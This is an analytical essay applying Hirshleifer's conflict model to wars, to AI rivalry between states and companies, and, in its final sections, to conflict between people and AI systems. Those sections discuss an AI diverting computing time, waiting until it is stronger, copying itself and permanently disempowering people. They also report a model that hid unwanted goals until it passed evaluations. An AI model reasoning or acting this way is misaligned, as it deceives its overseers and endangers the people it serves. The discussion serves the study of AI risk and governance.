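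He divides the Vietnam War by strategy. American forces overwhelmingly won the pitched battles against North Vietnamese and Vietcong main units. The North's leaders studied those defeats and moved more of their resources into guerrilla war in the South, where American firepower killed many civilians and the balance slowly shifted in the North's favor. The American bombing of the North from 1965 to 1968 was meant to make its leaders give up, but it did not change their war aims. In Hirshleifer's terms, North Vietnam switched to a less decisive form of fighting, in which a lead in men and weapons counted for less.

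### Nomads and voters

The nomads in Hirshleifer's example are a poor test of his explanation because pastoral tribes in North Africa, the Middle East and Central Asia had a military advantage over farming peoples for long periods. States that could not control the tribes negotiated with them almost as they would with other states, and the tribes conquered some of these states. A better test would compare tribes that fought in the same way but differed in wealth. If the poorer tribes raided more, that would support his explanation.

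In the abstract of his 1991 paper, Hirshleifer claimed that the paradox explains why governments redistribute income from rich to poor. On this view, the poor put proportionally more into politics because they have more to gain from it than from work.

Elections provide a simpler explanation. Each adult has one vote, so the poor have as much voting power per head as the rich without extra effort. Where most voters earn less than the average, a majority can gain from taxing the rich. One could tell the two explanations apart by looking at countries where the poor could not vote. If commitment is the cause, governments there should also have made concessions to strikes, riots and petitions, and winning the vote should have added little.

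Lobbying is closer to Hirshleifer's contest, but it looks less promising for the poor. Taxation reaches only part of what people earn, and large groups have trouble getting members to contribute. As shown earlier, these two features together can let the richer side gain even at m = 1.

### Estimating decisiveness from wars

All these cases depend on m, and above all on whether it exceeds 3, the value at which a richer side can start to pull ahead in the simplest case. In 2006 Garfinkel and Skaperdas suggested estimating it as a topic for future research. The contest success function shows what an estimate would involve. With a fighting multiplier b for side 1, taking logarithms gives

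ln(p₁/p₂) = m × ln(F₁/F₂) + m × ln b

A researcher with data on many battles could fit this line to the outcomes. The slope is m, and the constant term shows whether one side fights better for a given effort.

Battles between equal forces provide no information about m, since equal efforts give even odds whatever its value. Chang and colleagues cite France in 1940, where German forces overwhelmed the Allies although the two sides' military resources were roughly equal. In the equation, the constant term or luck accounts for that victory.

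The data are also misleading because commanders choose when to fight. An army that knows it is more skilled will accept battle when outnumbered and may still win. Across many such battles, troop numbers would seem to matter little, and the estimate of m would be too low unless the researcher could also measure skill.

Even a good estimate of m from battles might not apply to wars. In Vietnam the stronger side won the large battles but lost the war, so m may have been high in the battles and low in the war as a whole. The division of income between two states over many years depends on the value for the whole war.

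Arreguín-Toft's data allow a crude calculation of m for whole wars. If p is the chance of winning and the sides are equally skilled, the value of m that would let the weaker side win 30% of the time depends on how unequal the typical war was.

| Resource ratio in a typical war | m at which the weaker side wins 30% |
|---|---|
| 3.2 | 2.6 |
| 10 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.5 |

The first row places every war exactly at the threshold and measures size by population or soldiers alone. All the wars were at least that unequal, so 2.6 is near the top of the range, and every value is below 3. When both sides used the same kind of strategy, the stronger side won 76% of the time, which implies an m of about 1.3 at a resource ratio of 10.

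These estimates of m are probably too low. Weak states that see no hope of winning usually give in without a war, so the wars that do take place include too many in which the weaker side had a real chance. Counting surrenders and unresisted annexations would lower the weaker side's success rate and raise the implied m. At a resource ratio of 10, a success rate of 6% would imply an m of 4, at which the stronger side's lead grows.

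### Leads that grew into conquest

The stronger side won about 70% of the wars Arreguín-Toft studied, and many of those victories ended the loser's independence. Between 1830 and 1859 the Russian Empire conquered the Muslim peoples of the Caucasus in the Murid War. Chechen fighters attacked Russian columns from the beech forests and withdrew to mountain fortresses that only heavy artillery could break. The Russians eventually cut down the forests, brought up their guns and destroyed the fortresses. Arreguín-Toft also lists the war among those in which conciliation, such as bribes or amnesties, affected the outcome, so force may not fully explain the Russian victory.

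Britain's defeat of the two Boer republics in the South African War of 1899 to 1902 followed a similar course. After the British captured one republic's capital in March 1900, the surviving Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender. They chose guerrilla war, partly because they trusted the British to spare their families and farms. The British responded by setting up concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 Boer women and children died, and they won the war.

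In both wars the weaker side found a way of fighting that reduced its rival's advantage, and the stronger side then spent years removing the conditions that made it possible. A poorer side can choose a less decisive form of conflict only as long as its rival is unable or unwilling to stop it. Nineteenth-century armies also won quickly when weaker opponents met them in open battle with inferior weapons.

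The conflict between Azerbaijan and Armenia goes against both parts of Hirshleifer's claim. Azerbaijan, the richer country, took back the disputed region of Nagorno-Karabakh by force in 2020 and 2023. It also made a slightly larger proportional effort in 2025, spending 6.5% of its GDP on the military against Armenia's 6.1%.

Conquests do not refute the model by themselves. At m = 1, a side with ten times its rival's resources should win 70% of fights to the finish, about as often as the strong won in Arreguín-Toft's data. But a conquest ends any catching up by the poorer side, because the loser has no next round and the winner faces its other neighbours with more land and people.

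The count of conquests also depends on when one judges each war's outcome. A summary of Arreguín-Toft's later book, also called *How the Weak Win Wars*, lists the American war in Afghanistan as a US victory, won in a few months in 2002. The Taliban, who lost power in that war, retook the country in August 2021.

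## Unequal AI between states or companies

No published work seems to apply Hirshleifer's full model to AI, so applying it here is an inference. Some models of AI rivalry use contest formulas like his but leave out the choice between producing and fighting. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), for example, models two states that either race towards superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in nearly all economically relevant work) or pause. The state with more computing power, research progress and GDP is more likely to win, but the weaker state cannot respond by moving resources from production into fighting.

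### What a lead in AI changes

A state's resources are the chips, electricity, skilled people and money it can use in a year. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a qualitative model of national power, lists similar inputs, plus water and datasets. An AI system that can do an engineer's work is also a resource, since its owner can use it to design a factory or look for flaws in a rival's software. For a company, fighting effort includes lawsuits, lobbying, advertising and hiring away a rival's staff.

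| Change | Part of the model it affects |
|---|---|
| More chips, electricity or AI workers | Resources |
| AI raises output in factories and offices | Productivity multiplier (a) |
| AI improves weapons, hacking or persuasion | Fighting multiplier (b) |
| Luck plays a smaller part in fights | Decisiveness (m) |
| AI speeds up research on AI | Growth outside the conflict, mainly for the leader |
| A rival copies new technology | Growth outside the conflict, for the follower |
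| A rival sabotages data centres | The leader's resources |

In the model, an AI lead that raises output and fighting strength equally has the same effect as extra wealth, but a lead in only one of them does not. Suppose two states have 100 units each and m = 1, so each starts with an income of 50. If AI doubles only one state's output, that state earns 62 and its rival earns 88. If AI doubles only its fighting strength, it earns 59 and its rival earns 41.

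These figures assume that a rival can take anything a state produces, which is far from true of two large states with secure borders. If a rival can reach only a tenth of output, a state with 200 units earns 187.5 and one with 100 earns 97.5, so a twofold lead shrinks only to 1.92-fold. The paradox is therefore weak between rivals that can take little of each other's output, even when conflict is indecisive.

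Companies under a working legal system also have secure property, but they compete for customers, which is closer to a contest over an outside prize. In such a contest, a better product helps even when more wealth no longer does. At m = 1, a company whose AI wins twice as many customers for the same effort gets two thirds of the market.

### Where conflict may be decisive

The strongest claims about decisiveness concern war. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) predicts that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out that the case for racing assumes such an AI is possible, and that this assumption needs its own defence. A disarming first strike would be close to the extreme where the stronger side takes everything, but nobody has observed one carried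 out with advanced AI, so the evidence is mostly predictions.

Those expectations already affect what people recommend. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government on a rivalry with China over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task a person can. Participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures.

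Roussel and colleagues include technological uncertainty in their model, where it works like low decisiveness. When uncertainty is near zero, the more capable state almost certainly wins, and two nearly equal states tend to race even if they expect a shared disaster. Moderate uncertainty makes pausing rational in more cases. Similarly, in Hirshleifer's model, two nearly equal sides waste the most when conflict is very decisive. Roussel and colleagues also find cases in which the leader pauses and the laggard races, because the leader's caution gives the laggard a chance to overtake. The laggard accepts a greater risk of disaster, much as Hirshleifer's poorer side commits a larger share of its means. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and its 15% chance of catastrophe from racing is an assumption based on surveys of researchers.

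*Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a review of contest models, calls the ratio formula at m = 1 well suited to cybersecurity investment and market competition, because extra spending in both brings gradual gains. This is a modelling judgement, and the review does not estimate m. In cyber operations, however, a single flaw can open a whole network, which suggests high decisiveness.

The ratio formula also implies that the outcome stays the same if both sides double their efforts. In 2019, AI governance researchers Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe questioned this in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* They used contest success functions to model ground invasions and attacks on software. In both models, as the two sides invested more, the attacker benefited at first and the defender later.

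A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and a side that makes an effort of t misses each flaw with probability e^(−t). The attacker can use only the flaws that it finds and the defender misses. If both sides make the same effort, the number of usable flaws is

100 × (e^(−t) − e^(−2t))

The number of flaws the attacker can use is about 9 at t = 0.1, peaks at 25 when t is about 0.7, and falls to about 5 at t = 3. At first, most of the flaws the attacker finds are still open. Later, the defender has fixed nearly everything the attacker could find, and at t = 3 even an attacker with unlimited effort would have only 5 flaws to use. AI that made searching easier for both sides could therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

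*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) reaches a less comforting result for defenders, because in its model the attacker's AI also weakens the defender's. It compares how much one more unit of AI raises insecurity when the attacker buys it with how much one more unit lowers insecurity when the defender buys it. Below 1, this ratio favours the defender. With its terms rearranged, the paper's formula for a single target is

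ratio = (h′/h) / (δs) + d × (h′/h + |δ′|/δ)

Here d is the defender's investment in AI, h is the boost that AI gives to an attack, and δ and s determine how much each unit of defence achieves. A prime marks the rate of change as the attacker invests more. The second term grows with d, so a defender can lose its advantage by investing more. Suppose the first term is 0.5, and another unit of attacking AI strengthens attacks by 2% and makes defensive AI 1% less effective. The ratio then passes 1 once the defender has invested about 17 units. Those units still protect the defender, but beyond that point the attacker gains more from another unit of investment than the defender does. The paper treats the ratio as a local measure, since the outcome also depends on costs and on how each side responds.

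Cheap weapons also favour the poorer side in another way. According to *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a system that costs thousands of dollars can now reliably destroy one that costs millions. A small, specialised model that helps a drone hit its target can therefore matter more in war than a far larger general-purpose model. In Hirshleifer's terms, this raises the poorer side's fighting multiplier and lowers the minimum cost of an effective force, but it gives no information about m.

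Fighting over territory looks less decisive than a disarming strike. Ukraine was still fighting Russia in 2025, partly because of foreign aid, even though Russia had about 12 times its GDP. AI might shorten such wars by finding targets faster, but the occupier would still have to control the population afterwards.

### Leads that feed on themselves

Most arguments that an AI lead will last are about growth outside the conflict. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two economic blocs, without any fighting, and tracks the gaps between them in technology, AI use and hardware. In the model, better AI spreads faster through the economy, developers learn from wider use how to improve it, and higher income pays for more hardware.

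When hardware is plentiful, the main loop runs between use and technology. A gap in use widens the gap in technology at a yearly rate β, and a gap in technology widens the gap in use at a yearly rate ρ. If each gap would otherwise close at 20% a year, a lead grows when β × ρ is above 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. It therefore grows if both rates are 0.25 and fades if both are 0.15, whatever its size. In Hirshleifer's repeated conflict, by contrast, when the decisiveness parameter m is 4, a lead grows only once it has passed the tipping point.

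Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with parameters drawn at random from wide ranges. In 76% to 80% of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the lead was self-reinforcing. In 39% to 62% of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years.

These percentages depend heavily on the ranges. The crucial parameter is the rate at which a technology gap widens itself, which represents AI speeding up AI research. Sytsma drew it evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so in five eighths of the draws it was positive, which makes the lead grow. It was positive in 96% of the runs that reached the 100-fold gap. The simulations are therefore better evidence about what would make a lead last than about how likely a lead is to last, and Sytsma does not present them as forecasts.

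The upper limit of 0.5 comes from estimates by Eth and Davidson. Recent progress in AI software has been equivalent to doubling computing power about every six months, and they think that automating AI research could make this progress three to six times as fast. Sytsma takes a fourfold speed-up, then assumes that half of software progress matters for the quality of the technology and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed. This gives about 0.53.

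The quarter is a guess, and a tenth would give 0.21. The estimates also don't translate directly into the parameter, because they describe a steady difference in growth rates. In the model, the parameter multiplies the existing gap, so growth accelerates as the lead grows. If a leader starts with 1.65 times its rival's technology and the growth rates differ by a steady 0.5, it has about 245 times as much after ten years. With the parameter at 0.5, the ratio would have more than 30 digits. The upper end of the range therefore implies much more explosive growth than the research behind it does.

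Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay by Tom Davidson that he calls speculative, gives a simpler argument. Today, a country with eight times another's GDP keeps the same lead if both grow at the same rate. If AI and robots can do all work, output can buy more workers, who produce more output, and growth may keep accelerating. In the essay's formula, a country's growth rate is proportional to the size of its economy:

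Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

Suppose two blocs start with 60% and 40% of world output, a ratio of 1.5. When the larger bloc's output has doubled, the ratio is 2. When that output has grown tenfold, the ratio is 6, and when it has grown a hundredfold, the ratio is 51.

Countries that trade with each other grow as one economy, so a country with 25% of world output, like the United States, could not outgrow a trading bloc of all the others. It would need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is plausible, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar gain would take the United States to about 70%. The leader would also need foreign suppliers, since no country can make advanced chips alone. Cutting off trade might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third, but if the economy were doubling every year or faster, a short slump would matter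 little compared with lasting dominance.

If rivals could fight over all of a leader's income, the leader would have to grow much faster than they do to keep its lead. By the rule for repeated conflict at m = 1, its growth factor in each round would have to be 3 times its rival's to hold a threefold lead, 4 times to hold an eightfold lead and 11 times to hold a 99-fold lead. Ordinary differences in economic growth are far smaller. But if a rival can fight over only a tenth of output, a growth advantage of 4% per round is enough to keep a twofold lead. Whether an AI leader pulls away may therefore depend more on how much of its income others can fight over than on how decisive the fighting is.

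### Copying and the follower's lag

The objection Davidson takes most seriously is diffusion, in which a follower copies what a leader had to discover, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century. He notes that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on American training techniques. OpenAI made systems like its o1 model much easier to reproduce merely by announcing o1 with a graph of its performance against computing time. When companies sell access to their models, others can also train on the outputs.

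He expects technology to keep spreading because American AI would be worth most when combined with factories and workers abroad. For example, American AI systems would tell German workers how to build robots in German factories, and competition among AI companies might leave much of the profit to the Germans. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest only through a coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. Such an effort would most likely be an alliance that extends the current export controls on AI chips to shut out authoritarian countries.

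In the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo objected that people copy at human speed. If the leader's progress were 100 times as fast as normal, engineers who needed a year to take apart a new product would finish long after it was obsolete. Spying would also get harder once AI systems had replaced the employees who know the secrets. Davidson replied that followers would have AI as well, and that copying should speed up at least as much as inventing. Kokotajlo agreed that this would hold if the followers' AI were about as good, but he was imagining a leader months ahead of everyone else. Davidson accepted that a six-month lead during very rapid progress might be too large for followers to close by copying. They still disagreed mainly about how soon factories and robots would follow.

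A lag in months can be converted into a ratio of the leader's resources to the follower's. If software were a side's only resource, a follower six months behind would have half the leader's resources at the present doubling time of about six months. The ratio would rise steeply if doubling times fell to the one or two months implied by estimates for automated research.

| Doubling time of AI software | Resource ratio at a six-month lag | Income ratio at m = 1 | Income ratio at m = 4 |
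|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 | 1 | 1.9 |
| 2 months | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| 1 month | 64 | 7.1 | 80 |

The follower's time lag does not grow from one row to the next. At m = 1 it still wins back most of the difference, but at m = 4 the leader's advantage grows in the last two rows. Real economies also depend on land, factories and people, which don't double in a month, so the table overstates the ratios.

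In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo argued from history that a project a few years ahead could gain overwhelming power even if AI improved gradually. He later called this argument wrong in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, although he stands by two of its points. He wrote that if the lead project produces only a small part of general progress, keeping a three-year lead while progress speeds up is almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead to thirty years was in the twentieth century. His 2025 scenario avoids this difficulty because the leader's own AI produces most of the progress.

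Followers can copy only the capabilities they can see. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models AI firms that might agree to slow down, and assumes that rivals see a firm's new capabilities only when it deploys them. The longer the delay before deployment, the larger the lead a firm can build before anyone responds, and the more tempting it is to break the agreement. Deploying later may protect a lead from copying, but in the model it also postpones profits.

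The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology in case China develops it first.

### Sabotage by the weaker side

A follower that cannot copy the leader fast enough might slow it down instead. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They think sabotage is relatively easy, so the threat of it should discourage the attempt.

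In Hirshleifer's model, a poorer side that cares only about this year's income would never destroy its rival's resources. Suppose the sides have 800 and 100 units and m = 1, so that the poorer side takes 200 from a pool of 600. If it destroys 500 of its rival's units, the two have 300 and 100, and the poorer side's income falls to 100. Destruction lowers its income at every m, because a richer rival always leaves more to take.

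Sabotage makes sense for the poorer side if it fears for its survival. If p is the chance of winning everything, the same attack raises that chance from a third to a half, even though it shrinks the prize from 600 to 200. Sabotage also makes sense if the leader is about to grow too far ahead to catch. Both motives fit the situation that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, in which one state's success would threaten the others' security. A threat of sabotage therefore targets the resource ratio and the leader's growth, while decisiveness affects how much the weaker side has to fear.

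In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the proposal is both necessary and sufficient only if several assumptions hold. For instance, rivals must notice a dangerous project in time, which is harder when a developer keeps its best systems to itself, and the project must stay vulnerable to sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) instead recommends a more resilient AI ecosystem, modelled on developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. A state that can ride out a rival's first use of AGI has less to fear from being second, and so less reason to race or strike early. But the same resilience would make a leader's data centres harder to sabotage, so the two strategies conflict.

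*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that racing for superintelligence would cause the great-power conflict that states hope to win, and favours a treaty instead. Inspectors would need access to data centres, which might reveal military secrets. States could reduce this risk by keeping the computers that train superintelligence separate from those that run military AI.

Timing matters when a follower tries to hold a leader back. Sytsma simulated a follower that steps in once the leader's income is five times its own, for example by restricting the leader's access to chips and to supplies for building data centres. When the lead came from wider use and reinvestment, a medium-strength effort prevented a 100-fold gap in 68% of cases. When AI was speeding up its own improvement, the same effort worked in only 6% of cases.

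Countries that cannot hope to lead in AI can still keep some leverage. Davidson, in *Tom Davidson's Shortform*, suggests that allies of the United States make a deal for access to its AI and keep the ability to destroy American data centres if it cuts them off. He advises them to build factories, robots and batteries, which become more valuable as AI improves. He also advises those with nuclear weapons to keep the ability to strike back after an attack. The advice on production fits the version of Hirshleifer's model in which the two sides need each other's output.

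## People against AI systems

In the rivalries between states and companies, AI was a tool that one side owned. An AI system could also be a contestant itself, if it pursued goals that conflicted with what people want. It wouldn't need to be conscious or hate people, because Hirshleifer's model requires only that a contestant shift its effort to whatever brings in the most income. For an AI system, income could mean computing time or anything else that serves its goals.

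### The AI system as the poorer side

An AI system starts out owning nothing. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that the law treats it as the property of whoever made it. It cannot hold money or enforce a contract, and its owner may copy, alter or delete it at will. Its resources, in the sense of Hirshleifer's model, are whatever it can use without permission, such as computing time diverted from its assigned work or help from people it has persuaded.

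In Hirshleifer's model, the poorer side fights partly because it would lose most of what it produced anyway. An AI system without property would lose everything it produced. If its goals only partly match its owner's, the owner also has good reason to replace it when a better match is available. Salib and Goldstein conclude that threats of punishment cannot deter such a system, because it already expects to be shut down or reprogrammed.

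Suppose people have 9,999 units of resources, an AI system has 1, the two fight equally well, and m = 1. People spend 99 units on fighting and use the rest to produce 9,900. The AI system spends its unit on fighting and takes 1% of the output, or 99 units. If each round's income becomes the next round's resources, people go from having 9,999 times the AI system's resources to 99 times after the first round, and the two are equal after the fourth.

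At m = 4, the AI system takes only about 2 units in the first round, and people's lead settles near 235-fold. People are therefore better off with decisive conflict while they are the richer side, and with less decisive conflict once they are not.

These figures overstate the AI system's gains, because they count everything people produce as within its reach. If it could reach only 1% of their output, it would take about 10 units in the first round instead of 99. If effective weapons have a minimum cost, an AI system with so few resources may be unable to fight at all.

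AISafety.info's *AI can win a conflict against us* suggests that a weak AI system might just obey, one about as powerful as people might make deals, and a sufficiently capable one might try to take control. This differs from Hirshleifer's forecast for the weaker side because his poorer side can lose one round and fight again in the next. An AI system that people catch stealing computing time may not get a second round, so it has reason to wait until it is stronger.

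An AI system's obedience is weak evidence that it shares people's goals. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic deliberately produced a version of its model Claude with unwanted goals. In testing, the model planned to hide those goals until it had passed its evaluations.

### When the AI system is richer

If an AI system came to command more resources than people do, the paradox would favour people. Once people have put everything into fighting, the division of income for a given m depends only on the AI system's combined advantage, which is its lead in resources multiplied by its lead in fighting skill (b). At m = 1, a combined advantage of 100 leaves people about 10% of the income, and one of 10,000 leaves them about 1%. At m = 4, the same advantages leave them 0.85% and 0.02%.

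People's income, unlike their share, also depends on whether the advantage comes from wealth or skill. In every row of the table, people have 100 units and the combined advantage is 100.

| AI system's resources | AI system's fighting skill (people = 1) | People's income at m = 1 | People's income at m = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 905 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 8 |
| 100 | 100 | 9 | 0.8 |

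Under secure property, people would have an income of 100. At m = 1, they end up with 900 against an AI system that is merely rich, because it produces a great deal that they can take. They end up with about 9 against one that is merely good at fighting, because it has modest resources, produces little, and takes most of the combined output.

People also gain here when the rival becomes more productive. If the rival has 1,000 units and fights ten times as well, a tenfold rise in its productivity would raise people's income at m = 1 from 90 to 905.

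### Decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other strengths large enough to allow complete world domination. Under Hirshleifer's formula, no finite lead is large enough, because a side that makes any effort gets some share. Anyone who expects a decisive strategic advantage must therefore think that the formula fails when the gap is very wide.

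*Precedents for the Unprecedented*, a LessWrong essay, supports Bostrom's view. It argues that the first agent with a decisive lead in intelligence and strategy could make formal checks and balances irrelevant, so that nobody else could contest its choices. *On visions of a good future for humanity*, also on LessWrong, adds that a superintelligence would probably seek control even if control was not its aim, because controlling its surroundings would make almost any goal easier to reach.

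Replacing the ratio formula with the difference formula is enough to produce this result. With 200 units of effort against 100, the odds are 2 to 1 under the ratio formula with m = 1, but 148 to 1 under the difference formula with k = 0.05. With 400 units against 100, the difference formula gives odds of more than 3 million to 1. No experiment or war has shown which formula would describe a fight between people and a far more capable AI system.

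People would also lose everything if they could not fight. In the model, they gain on a richer rival by committing all their resources to the conflict. Against an AI system with 10,000 units and equal skill, people who could bring only 10 of their 100 units into the fight would get 3% of the income at m = 1 instead of 10%. Salib and Goldstein describe weapons that would reduce this share to zero because they are cheap, kill people without damaging the world's resources, and act too fast for anyone to respond. They call AI systems with this kind of superiority "high-power" and think law can do nothing about them.

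People would also have to act together. Salib and Goldstein treat all people as one player and all AI systems as another. That may be nearly true of copies of one AI system with identical goals, but it overstates how united people are, since their interests already differ. An AI company gets the benefit of shutting down a troublesome system, but most of the risk of retaliation falls on everyone else.

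Hacking provides some evidence for a large skill advantage. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it considered too good at finding and exploiting security flaws to release publicly. But a high b in hacking need not mean a high b in a conflict that also involves power stations, soldiers and the physical control of computers.

*What would power-seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, replies to Bostrom that power-seeking agents with conflicting goals very often settle into mutual benefit, avoidance or indifference, and that there is no reason to expect different odds between people and AI. Its examples from nature are a biased sample, though, because species that lost everything are no longer around to observe. The claim is also about agents that each have power, so it applies much better to a contest in which each side can hurt the other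 than to the lopsided one Bostrom had in mind.

### A share of income or a chance of survival

If p is the share of output that people receive, 10% of an AI system's vast output could make them richer than they have ever been. But if p is their chance of winning everything, 10% means they have a 90% chance of losing everything.

Salib and Goldstein's model uses the second reading. In the model, an attack is an attempt to disempower the other side permanently, because an opponent that survives defeat may regroup and strike back. People would attack by shutting the AI system down, retraining it or taking total control of it. An attack by the AI system would be anything that permanently stopped people from pursuing their goals.

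A successful final attack would also spare the AI system, like any long-term rival, the spending and losses of later rounds. When the AI system has 10,000 units and people have 100, with equal skill and m = 1, each round of a continuing conflict leaves it with 8,190 units, because it spends 905 on fighting and loses another 905 to people. Without an opponent it would have all 10,000, so eliminating people would gain it about 1,810 units in every later round. The AI system gains more from ending the conflict when people would do better in a continuing one, so at m = 4, where people do worse, it would gain only about 410.

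The AI system might hold back from the final attack because of what it would lose by fighting. Like Skaperdas and Vaidya, Salib and Goldstein point out that the destruction caused by a war leaves room for a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. People's share in that settlement depends on their chances of winning a war.

| People's chance of winning | Share of resources that war destroys | People's share in settlements that both sides prefer to war |
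|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 40% to 60% |
| 10% | 20% | 8% to 28% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.8% to 20.8% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% to 50.5% |

When people have little chance of winning, the most they can hope for depends almost entirely on how much a war would destroy. Salib and Goldstein therefore suggest ways to make an attack harmful to an AI system even if people lost. One is an off switch that works only some of the time. Another is a system that would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency. This might hurt an AI system far more than people, since most ordinary computing runs on other hardware.

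Such a threat works only if the AI system believes it and cannot disable the mechanism first. A settlement also has to hold when the two sides' relative strength changes. If people expect an AI system to become much stronger, they have a reason to attack while they still can, and the AI system has a reason to attack before they do. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems general rights to privacy, partly because two sides that cannot judge each other's strength find it harder to compromise.

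### Copies

An AI system can copy itself in moments, whereas people take decades to raise and train a new worker. But a copy needs chips and electricity to run, so copying adds to an AI system's resources only if it controls spare hardware. As long as people own the computers, the system has to take them or trade for them, so its growth is part of the conflict. If it owned chip factories and power stations that people could not reach, it could grow independently of the conflict.

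In the second case, people's share would shrink while their income grew, as happens to any poorer side whose rival grows outside the conflict. Suppose m = 1 and the AI system grows from 10,000 units to 10.24 million (ten doublings) while people stay at 100. Their share falls from 10% to 0.3%, but their income rises from 905 units to about 31,900. At m = 4, their share falls from 0.85% to 0.003%, and their income rises from 82 to about 330. People would be better off, provided they survived and the AI system never found it worthwhile to eliminate them.

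Salib and Goldstein would not let AI systems reproduce or improve themselves freely. They note that even a system less intelligent than people could be dangerous because it can copy itself and work around the clock.

### Whether an AI system needs people's work

In the cases above, people put everything into fighting, so the AI system would lose no output by eliminating them. It would lose output if it needed something that people make. In the version of Hirshleifer's model with s above 1, the poorer side always produces something, which makes the richer side's own production worth more.

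Salib and Goldstein think people's work could stay valuable to AI systems for a long time, even after AI is better at every task. They argue from comparative advantage, the economic principle that the gains from trade depend on what each side gives up to do a job. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour gains by paying an accountant $300 to do her taxes, even if she could do them herself in half an hour, because she can earn $500 in that time.

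An AI system can copy itself, so its time is not scarce in the way a lawyer's is. Whether it gains by hiring people depends on whether they use up the resource it lacks most. Suppose that repairing a server takes a robot one unit of energy and one hour of an AI chip's time, while a person needs ten units of energy and no chip. The AI system gains more by hiring the person if an hour of chip time is worth more to it than nine units of energy. If energy is its bottleneck, it gains more by using the robot, and it also has a reason to take the energy that keeps people alive.

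Comparative advantage alone does not guarantee a living wage. An AI system would pay a worker no more for a repair than it would cost the system to do the work itself. If that buys less food than the worker needs, the worker cannot live on the wage. People would then depend on property they already owned, such as land and power stations, and on whether they could keep it.

### What law and trade could change

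Salib and Goldstein argue that people and a moderately powerful AI system are in a prisoner's dilemma: each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, but both would be better off at peace. They illustrate this with these payoffs, in which only the order of the numbers matters.

| | People attack | People leave the AI system alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI system attacks | 1,000 each | AI system 5,000, people 0 |
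| AI system leaves people alone | AI system 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Simply protecting AI systems from deletion would be a fragile solution. If people exploited an obedient system, they would get 5,000 and it would get nothing. To make obedience worthwhile, they would have to give it more than 1,000, and they would still prefer exploiting it as long as they kept more than 3,000. A total of 5,000 is enough to meet both conditions, but they could not be met if an attack on a passive opponent yielded only 3,999.

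One proposal is to let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. A contract between humans and AI systems not to exterminate each other would be worthless, since no court would be left to enforce it, but courts could enforce many small trades. If each trade brings each side 3 units, 1,667 trades bring it more than the 5,000 it would gain from a successful attack. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports the proposal and builds on it, but concedes that the idea looks risky and would probably be very unpopular.

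The count of 1,667 leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would in general only mean more trades, which is too optimistic. If each trade is worth a fraction d of the one before, an endless series is worth 3/(1 − d), which exceeds 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. At d = 0.999, trading forever is worth 3,000, and attacking is better. With one trade a day, 0.9994 means valuing next year's gains at about 80% of today's, which seems plausible, but with one a month it means valuing them at more than 99%. The condition would be easier to meet if gains grew over time.

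Each side must also trust the other, because mutual attack remains an equilibrium. If peaceful trade is worth X in total, trading is better only if the probability that the other side will trade is above 1,000/(X − 4,000). That is 99.9% when X is 5,001, 50% when it is 6,000 and 10% when it is 14,000. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to become very large, and they see legal rights as a way for people to signal that they intend to trade.

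They support the link between trade and peace with research on human conflicts, including a 1999 review that found about twice as many studies associating trade with peace as with conflict. In those cases the two sides needed each other's goods, but people and a far more capable AI system may not.

Hirshleifer's model suggests that securing an AI system's earnings would not be enough to draw it away from fighting. Suppose people have 99 units, the AI system has 1, m is 1, and the system can keep all its wages while people's output can still be seized. If it puts all its effort into fighting, the last bit brings in 8.1 units of income per unit of effort, compared with 1 from working. If it is ten times as good as people at both fighting and working, the returns are 16 and 10. Working becomes the better use of that last bit of effort only when the system is about 17 times as good.

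Protecting people's property changes this more quickly. If only a tenth of people's output can be seized, the AI system ten times as good at everything puts about three quarters of its effort into work.

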